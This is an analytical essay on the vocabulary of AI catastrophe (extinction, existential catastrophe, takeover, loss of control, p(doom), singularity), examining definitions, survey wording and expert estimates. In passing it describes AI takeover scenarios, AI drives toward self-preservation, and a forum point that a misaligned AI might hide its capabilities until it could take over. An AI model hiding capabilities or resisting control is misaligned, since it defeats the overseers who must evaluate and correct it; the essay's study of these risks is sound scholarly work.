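# Names for AI catastrophe: how terms such as extinction, takeover and loss of control shape debate, and when a new term adds content

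## The main terms and what each one names

Some AI researchers, company heads and philosophers think that artificial intelligence could cause a disaster for the whole human species, but there is no agreed name for it. Writers call it extinction, existential catastrophe, AI takeover, loss of control, the singularity, doom, omnicide (the killing of all or almost all humans) or gradual disempowerment. These terms mean different things, though some writers use several of them as synonyms. Extinction is an end state, a takeover is an event, and "p(doom)" is a person's estimate of how likely the worst outcome is. Much of the technical vocabulary grew out of a 2002 philosophy paper. Headline writers took up the word "extinction" in May 2023.

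Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though authors set different thresholds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) sets the threshold at outperforming at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. Misalignment doesn't require malice, and a weak misaligned system may do little harm. That is why MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as coming from AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

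### Label, definition, scenario, mechanism

A hypothetical example from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) helps distinguish four things that people often confuse. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It obeys by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing everyone, including the person who asked the question.

The label is the phrase a writer uses for a possible catastrophe, such as "existential risk" or Bostrom's heading "badly programmed superintelligence". The definition sets the conditions a future must meet for the label to apply, and so determines the label's extension, the set of futures it covers. The scenario is the story of what happens. In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into computing hardware. The mechanism is the chain of causes that leads there. In this case, programmers turn what should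 have been a subgoal into the machine's highest goal, more hardware serves that goal, and nobody can stop the machine from taking the material.

In Bostrom's sketch, the machine annihilates humankind "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He doesn't explain how the advantage would give it that power. The omission is reasonable in one short entry in a long list, but a reader who remembers the label and the picture may not notice it.

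The next entry in the list is a doomsday virus created by a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic. Everybody could die in either case, so "extinction" fits both. But someone choosing between paying for laboratory security and paying for research on machine goals needs to know the mechanism, which the word leaves out.

### What kind of thing each term names

| Term | Kind of thing | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
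| Extinction | Outcome | No humans are left |
| Existential catastrophe | Outcome | Humanity ends, or permanently loses most of its potential |
| AI takeover | Event | AI systems gain decisive power over humanity, whether or not people survive |
| Loss of control | Condition | AI systems operate outside human control |
| Gradual disempowerment | Process | People lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state |
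| Singularity | Period of change | Machine intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply to foresee |
| Takeoff | Period of change | AI passes from roughly human level to far above it |
| p(doom) | Estimate | A person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe |

These terms name different things, even though most of them can apply to the same scenario. For example, someone might put p(doom) at 20% before a fast takeoff in which developers lose control of a system, the system takes over, and everyone dies. But a takeover can also leave people alive, and a terrorist's virus can cause human extinction without any machine being in charge. Loss of control may be brief or permanent, trivial or fatal, depending on the definition. People often leave the "doom" in p(doom) undefined, so two people can give the same number and expect different futures.

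"Singularity" and "takeoff" do not name anything bad. MacAskill argues in one paper that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, and counts longer healthy lives and great material abundance among the possible results. Writers need to specify whose takeover they mean, because the same paper lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger separate from AI takeover.

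### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

"Existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in the 2002 paper, has the longest history of definitions. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Scope is personal, local or global, and intensity is endurable or terminal, which gives six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

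For a single person, Bostrom counts a life sentence or a permanent severe brain injury as "terminal", as well as death, so "existential risk" covered more than extinction from the start. He divides existential disasters into four groups, and only the "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In the "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", humanity or some successor continues for a time, but in a state far short of what it could have reached.

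The definition leaves out disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, so a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would count as endurable. *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this literature, argues in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and pushes mass suffering into a lesser category. Bostrom had written plainly that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, which answers the complaint about the definition. It does less about what the word suggests beyond its definition, and a reader may well wince to see a world war described as endurable.

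Ten years later, Bostrom (2012) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. (The journal *Global Policy* printed the paper in 2013, and many authors cite that year.) Under the new wording, an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes an end that comes after humanity has realized a good part of its potential, for instance when the universe runs down, and "desirable" adds a value judgement.

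Bostrom is open that the term "existential catastrophe" depends partly on values. His new classification includes human extinction and permanent stagnation, which can be described without saying what is good. It also includes "flawed realization", where humanity reaches full technological maturity but gets little of value from it, and "subsequent ruination", where a good start later goes to waste. Identifying either of these last two requires a view about what is worth having, so two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

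Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species. A superintelligence that killed everyone and kept running would be intelligent and would come from Earth. If it also counts as life, the standard story of AI killing us all is not "human extinction" in Bostrom's terms. It would be a "flawed realization", the category in which Bostrom puts a future where unconscious machines replace biological minds. Bostrom's 2002 paper had classed a badly programmed superintelligence as a "bang".

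Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, raised a different problem. A totalitarian regime might take over the Earth and leave only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If this counts as an existential catastrophe and people do escape, the loss was never permanent, but if it doesn't count, the term excludes the sort of event it was coined to describe. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

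Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, wrote out versions of this as formulas. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and E the expected value. In one version, C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. The choice matters. Take invented numbers: the future is worth 100 in expectation now and 0 after extinction, and a dictatorship leaves a one-in-five chance of full recovery. Expected value drops from 100 to 20, a loss of 80. With α at 50% the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, and with α at 90% it isn't, though nothing about the dictatorship has changed.

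The formula also gives an odd result in Greaves's example of a dictatorship that is secretly permanent. If citizens discover that they can never overthrow it, the expected value of the future collapses, so under the formula the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather call the discovery evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened, and so leans towards a version that counts only what an event would cause.

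On this approach, even human extinction is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that a takeover by AI without feelings, combined with human extinction, need not be one if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. Few people outside philosophy would expect the term to be used this way. Greaves also has some sympathy for the objection that "existential" is a strange word for cases in which nothing obviously stops existing, but keeps it for continuity with earlier discussions.

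In the best-known recent definition, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk a risk that threatens such destruction. The book names three forms: a world without humans, a world in which civilization has collapsed and cannot recover, and a world with civilization intact but locked into a terrible form. Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential must be lost. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared these definitions, suggests specifying "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and points out that such a catastrophe could be slow or could pass without anyone noticing. One of Ord's examples, a permanent decision to give up further technological progress, need not kill anyone.

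Global catastrophic risk is a looser term, and the harm need not be permanent. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it for risks that could cause death and destruction on a global scale. Their introduction counts a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe but not one with 10,000, and leaves the threshold between them vague. Many global catastrophes would not be existential, because humanity would recover. Conversely, a peaceful slide into a permanent dystopia that its inhabitants are fairly content with would be existential but not a global catastrophe, because it would have no death toll.

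Actual usage is much messier than the definitions. Convergence Analysis quotes a paper on pandemics that gives each pandemic a small chance of "causing an existential risk". A risk is already a chance of something, so "risk" here presumably means a catastrophe, or perhaps just extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, mentions the wide definition and then treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its own purposes. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) goes further and limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord sensibly advised saying "extinction risk" wherever it will do, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

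### How "extinction" became the public word

The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, fitted this advice, whether or not its drafters had it in mind. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023).

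The sentence names an outcome but gives no mechanism, date or probability. A signatory could have been thinking of a misaligned superintelligence or of a terrorist with a chatbot and a laboratory, and could have thought either one likely or very remote. That must have made it easier to sign. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is also loose, since people rank both among the worst disasters without supposing that they would kill everyone. Bostrom had left open whether even an all-out nuclear war would do that.

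The Center for AI Safety said in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement would open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. An announcement posted the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, gave a more political aim, expressing the hope of moving "AI x-risk" further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise in public without seeming eccentric. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a broader term than "extinction", which the statement itself used. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, which explains the term to AI safety researchers, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

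The press divided in the same way. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) kept the statement's word, "extinction", in its headline, as did the Los Angeles Times, which also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The Decoder's *Existential risk* used the philosophers' term for the same statement. "Disempowerment" is also used inconsistently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists it among the immediate risks of AI, next to misinformation, whereas MacAskill writes that many people expect humanity to be permanently disempowered if nobody manages to align superintelligent AI.

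In May 2023, readers saw the same sentence presented under the names AI risk, extinction, x-risk and existential risk. How does a name affect a debate, and when does it add knowledge about the thing it names?

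## How the choice of term changes a probability

Take someone who thinks about the future of AI and imagines 100 equally likely ways it could go. In 8 of them, AI systems take over and everyone dies. In 12, AI systems take over and people live on without power. In 3, human beings use AI to wipe out humanity, perhaps with an engineered virus, and no machine is ever in charge. In 7, a human dictator uses AI to build a regime that nobody can ever overthrow. The remaining 70 contain none of these things. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for anybody's real beliefs. Each term picks out a different set:

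| Futures | Number | Extinction | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, everyone dies | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takeover, powerless survivors | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humans misuse AI, everyone dies | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent human dictatorship | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 70 | No | No | No |
| Total counted | | 11 | 20 | 30 |

If a journalist asks for "the risk from AI", this person can honestly answer 11%, 20% or 30%. If two people with exactly these beliefs were quoted in one article, the first at 11% and the second at 30%, readers would think they disagreed. Readers can just as easily miss a real disagreement. Suppose two people both say 20%, but the first means extinction and the second means takeover. If the second person holds the beliefs above, they put extinction at 11%, so the first person thinks it is nearly twice as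 likely.

### Takeover without extinction, extinction without takeover

The philosopher Adam Bales divides human disempowerment into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In the ordinary senses of these words, people are dominated when AI systems can impose their will on them, incapacitated when they can no longer act effectively on their own aims, and disenfranchised when they have no say in how anything is run, even if they are healthy and comfortable. Death is presumably the extreme case of incapacitation. An AI takeover disempowers humanity in at least one of these ways.

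None of the three requires anyone to die. In the invented example, 8 of the 20 takeovers (40%) end in extinction, and 8 of the 11 extinctions (73%) come from a takeover. The other 3 extinctions come from misuse without a takeover. Someone could revise their belief about either percentage without changing the other.

### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on aligning language models, has given different probabilities for differently described outcomes. Bove (2023), in Fortune, reported his view as a chance that AI "could take control of humanity and even annihilate it", which combines two outcomes. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quoted him as giving "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, and also a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most people dead. Anyone who remembers only the 50/50 figure will probably think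 Christiano puts the chance of human extinction at 50%.

In a 2023 post about his views on "doom", Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for AI takeover and for most humans dying. He wrote it because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the estimates. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't but go on to build smarter ones that do. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of that 20%, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9.

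His largest figure was 46%, for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. As *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows, this adds up as

22% (takeover) + 9% (mass death without takeover) + 15% (everything else) = 46%

The last 15% covers outcomes such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of very fast change. It is about a third of the total and involves neither takeover nor mass death. Adding the 22% for takeover to the 20% for mass death would count the 11% for mass death caused by takeover twice.

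None of the three headline figures is a probability of extinction. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half. He thought it quite possible that people would survive a takeover, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little. He also warned that the figures had only about half a significant figure of precision, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. So the difference between 20% and 22% is not meaningful. The difference between 22% and 46% is still meaningful, because the outcomes counted in the 22% are also counted in the 46%.

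The word "irreversibly" in that list affects the probability. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* pointed out that if AI kept a single immortal dictator in power, things would clearly be going badly, but whether they were irreversibly bad would depend on that one person's psychology. The same applies to the 7 dictatorships among the 100 futures. If they are reversible, the probability of existential catastrophe falls from 30% to 23%, though the first years under the dictator would look the same either way.

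### What people mean by p(doom)

Some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Even a speaker who says which event they mean has two more things to specify: by when, and assuming what. People often leave these out, as in the estimates reported by Axios, by International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and by *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026):

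| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None given | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | None given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI (reportedly) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
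| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "p(doom)" | None given | None given | Axios |

Williams may not be the most pessimistic person here, despite his 70% estimate, because that estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose he thought there was an 80% chance of one or the other. His overall estimate would then be 14% (70% of the remaining 20%) plus whatever risk remained with regulation or a slowdown, which could easily be lower than Irving's. Amodei and Musk seem to agree, but we can't tell from their numbers whether they do.

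Adding a condition can change a probability more than the choice of event does. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 futures nobody outside the AI companies restrains them, and that 24 of the 30 existential catastrophes fall among those 40. The probability of existential catastrophe is still 30%, but given no outside restraint it is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Christiano puts the probability of takeover by AI systems that people build at 15%, and would raise it to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover. But he also said that "no effort" isn't a fully coherent condition. Companies want products that work, and it is hard to say where ordinary engineering stops and effort to avoid takeover begins.

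A headline can also name a different event from the one the speaker described. During the public alarm of September 2026, Chivers (2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", under a headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a different complaint in *Notes on existential risk*. He calls "probability of doom" a "conceptual hazard", meaning a concept that can lead people into mistakes merely because they use it. He had heard people at AI companies cite their own probability fatalistically, even though their decisions would affect the outcome. He thinks the term's main use is marketing. This seems too harsh, since comparing two people's numbers can at least show that they disagree. But he is right that a single unconditional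 probability hides how much the outcome depends on what people do. Giving one probability with a particular policy and another without it would show some of this dependence.

Some of the spread in p(doom) would remain if everyone used the same definition. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, takes the term to mean the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and cites estimates that run from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). No choice of definition will close that gap. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and the answers fell into two clusters. One group sees future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own. The other sees it as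 an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, academics averaged 2.93 out of 5 and safety researchers 1.29. (There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.)

Field also found that 63% of respondents had, at most, heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Field sensibly concludes that communication about AI safety should start from clear concepts. Familiarity with the concepts may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read the literature.

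This survey's wording is also vague. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Those answers can be consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention, but reporters could give opposite impressions of the same experts by quoting only one result or the other.

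### When a narrower question gets a higher number

Large surveys have an advantage over interviews, which is that respondents answer a written question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. To see how much wording matters, they gave different respondents different versions of a question about the worst outcomes. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

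| Cause in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Grace and colleagues report the medians as "5% or 10%", and AI Impacts adds in its *FAQ* that only one question had a median of 10%. That must be the question about control, because a median of 10% means that at least half of the group answered 10% or more, and only the control wording drew that many such answers.

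This is odd, because the control wording is narrower. Let A be the event that AI advances cause extinction or something comparable, and B the event that they do so through people's inability to control AI. Every future in which both A and B hold is a future in which A holds, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In the invented example, 11 of the 100 futures end in extinction through AI, and 8 of those 11 involve AI out of human control. Someone who accepted these numbers could not consistently give the control version a higher probability than the general one. The 100-year version drew the smallest share of high answers, as it should, because a disaster within a century is also a disaster at some time.

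The rule applies to one person's beliefs, though, and no individual respondent broke it, because nobody answered both questions. But if every researcher were consistent, each would give the control version a figure no higher than the general one, so the median across all researchers could be no higher either. A reversal between two random groups therefore needs another explanation, and chance is one candidate. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference between 47% and 51% is about 2.4 percentage points. If the two groups held the same views, a gap of 4 points or more would occur about one time in ten.

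The medians also exaggerate the difference between the two sets of answers. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median stays at 5% until about half the group answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. A difference of four percentage points in the share of high answers was enough to double the median.

If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. One is the conjunction fallacy: people often judge a detailed story more probable than the bare outcome it leads to. The phrase "inability to control" suggests a story, while "AI advances" sounds like progress. The other is that some respondents may have read the control version as asking how likely it is that AI causes extinction if humans cannot control it. The wording allows that reading, which could justify a higher answer. Someone who gives loss of control a 20% chance, and extinction a 40% chance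 if control is lost, should answer 8% if the question asks for the chance that both happen, and 40% if it asks for the chance of extinction given loss of control.

A fourth question asked respondents how good or bad the long-run impact of human-level AI would be, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar, however the question is phrased. The medians support this, but the means differ more. The fourth question had a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general wording, even though "extremely bad" is, if anything, the broader category. Respondents to the fourth question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving room for the good outcomes may have lowered the probability they gave the worst one.

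Other surveys differ by far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Karger and others, which asked only about extinction by 2100 and got a median of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In the same line of research, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question listed the odds of some rare events as examples than they did in another version.

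The median jumped again in a newer edition of the AI Impacts survey, which the researchers ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and the median for the general wording had risen from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Concern rose by much less than the doubled median suggests. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023 if the earlier groups are pooled in the same way. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the same survey, attaches 1,489 answers to the 10% median, whereas Portfolio gives 1,489 as the total for all three wordings.

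### Two names for full automation, 69 years apart

The surveys contain a much larger inconsistency in the dates. Grace and colleagues asked one group when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of labor should presumably come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

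Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions produced such different dates. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the second question had already estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise may well have made full automation seem harder. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one sample. Portfolio reports that the dates in the newest edition of the survey are 2042 and 2098.

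The form of the question changed the forecasts even when the name and definition stayed the same. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 34 years.

A term can also stay the same while its definition changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, repeats the finding of a 69-year gap, but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". "Most professions" is a much weaker requirement than "every task". Under that definition, a long gap before full automation would be unsurprising, so a reader of the review cannot tell why the original result was strange.

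### The Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people attending a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 answered a version of the general AI Impacts question. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given a median of 5%.

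Much of the difference must come from who chose to hear about a book with that title, but the question also changed. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so the answers are conditional probabilities, like the 60% in the example above. They also had respondents choose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number. The lowest was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible", and the middle one was 40–60%. Respondents who thought the probability was 4% therefore had to choose the same range as those who thought it was one in a million, and anyone unsure who picked the middle range was counted as 50%.

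The ranges also exaggerate the effect of the talk. The median rose by 20 points because it crossed from one range to the next, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand moved the most, and nine of them raised their answer. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, and also that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

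### Whether "existential risk" should mean only extinction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. To end the confusion, they propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, since current discussion is mostly about extinction. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Ord also include unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. For the 100 futures, the narrower definition would lower the figure for existential risk from 30% to 11%. It would also remove the need to decide which surviving societies have lost most of their potential.

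Counting only extinction leaves out 19 futures, the 12 with powerless survivors and the 7 dictatorships. Many people in the field regard permanent disempowerment as being as bad as extinction, or nearly so. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, includes any risk comparable to human extinction in moral significance. The AI Impacts question puts "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the same sentence as extinction, which is some evidence against the claim that the discussion is mostly about extinction.

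Swoboda and colleagues' own account of how AI might go rogue also counts against the proposal. In that account, people fail to specify what they want, the machine protects itself and its goals, it improves itself far beyond human ability, and humans cannot regain control. These steps describe a takeover, but they stop before anybody dies, although the paper mentions human survival among the interests at stake. Christiano's figures show that a person can take the possibility of a takeover seriously and still expect many people to survive it. Under the proposal, "existential risk" and "extinction risk" would mean the same thing, and there would be no term for the larger set of outcomes that includes takeovers people survive.

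"Catastrophic risk" is the usual substitute, and its threshold can be very low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changes. By contrast, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

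People who work on AI safety have argued in online forums about the word "catastrophic". One complained that it would cover a bank losing $500 million. Another preferred it because it sounds more plausible than "existential" and avoids a dispute over whether literally everyone dies. They added that an AI unable to cause a lesser catastrophe probably couldn't cause an existential one, so preventing either takes much the same work. But they conceded that this argument has a flaw, because a misaligned AI might hide what it can do and attempt nothing until it could take over completely.

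In another thread, someone wished for a short term for any catastrophe as bad as a billion deaths or humanity losing control of its future. The replies offered "existential catastrophe", "global catastrophe", "extinction-level", "lasting catastrophe" and "doom", with the caveat that "doom" doesn't sound serious. "Existential catastrophe" comes closest, but many listeners take it to mean extinction. "Extinction-level" also suggests that everyone dies, and a global catastrophe needn't be permanent. The wished-for definition clearly covers 23 of the 100 futures, but whether it covers the 7 dictatorships depends on whether humanity has lost control of its future when one person still has it.

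## Singularity and takeoff: terms that combine several claims

"Singularity" combines several claims about how machine intelligence will change the world, whereas "existential catastrophe" combines several outcomes. A person can believe one of the claims and reject the rest. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the word, it can mean anything from a time of very fast change to the arrival of minds smarter than ours. "Slow takeoff" is similarly confusing on a smaller scale, because some people use it to mean a gradual rise in what AI can do and others take it to mean that the rise is a long way off.

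### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the subject through a memorial article, Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, published the year after the mathematician died. Ulam recalls a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Just before this, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that people might some day lose interest in science. Von Neumann had worked on the theory of computing, but nothing in the passage concerns intelligent machines.

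In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point around which a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so the function follows no trend as it nears the point. Ulam does not say whether the two friends meant the phrase in this technical sense.

The idea of the self-improving machine comes from a different source, the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever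 make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. That proviso is the important part for anyone worried about catastrophe, but the philosopher David Chalmers stops just before it when he quotes the passage (Chalmers 2010), as does organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. Vinge's singularity is a point that people cannot see past, whereas Ulam's is one past which human affairs cannot continue. Vinge acknowledged the change in 2001, when he said that von Neumann's notion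 was "not quite the same thing" because Vinge himself saw the fundamental cause as technology creating something smarter than a human.

Vinge did not keep to one meaning either. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls "the superhumanity" the essence of the singularity, and later gives its essence as the "intellectual runaway". In a 1995 Wired interview, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". A mind smarter than ours, a chain of machines designing better machines and a limit on forecasting are three different ideas. His argument also depended on a steady trend in computer hardware, his main reason for expecting superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it: AI, computer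 networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Other writers defined the singularity by accelerating technological change, without requiring a superhuman mind. A 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction describes it as the point when technology changes so quickly that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), reached a much larger public by arguing from exponential trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045.

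An exponential trend has no singular point on it, though. If technology x starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate r, then

x(t) = x₀ × e^(rt)

which is finite at every date. It also has the same shape everywhere, so people at any point on the curve would see slow change behind them and fast change ahead. A date for the singularity on such a curve has to come from a milestone, such as the year when a computer matches a brain. For the curve itself to shoot up to infinity, the growth rate must rise along with the level. In the simplest case the rate is kx, so that

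x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k × x₀ × t)

With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05, growth starts at 5% a year and the formula reaches infinity after 20 years. Nothing physical would follow it that far, but its curve still has a different shape from an exponential. Moore's law describes exponential growth, while Good's machines, which use their intelligence to increase intelligence, might produce something like this second curve.

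### Three schools, and how their claims come apart

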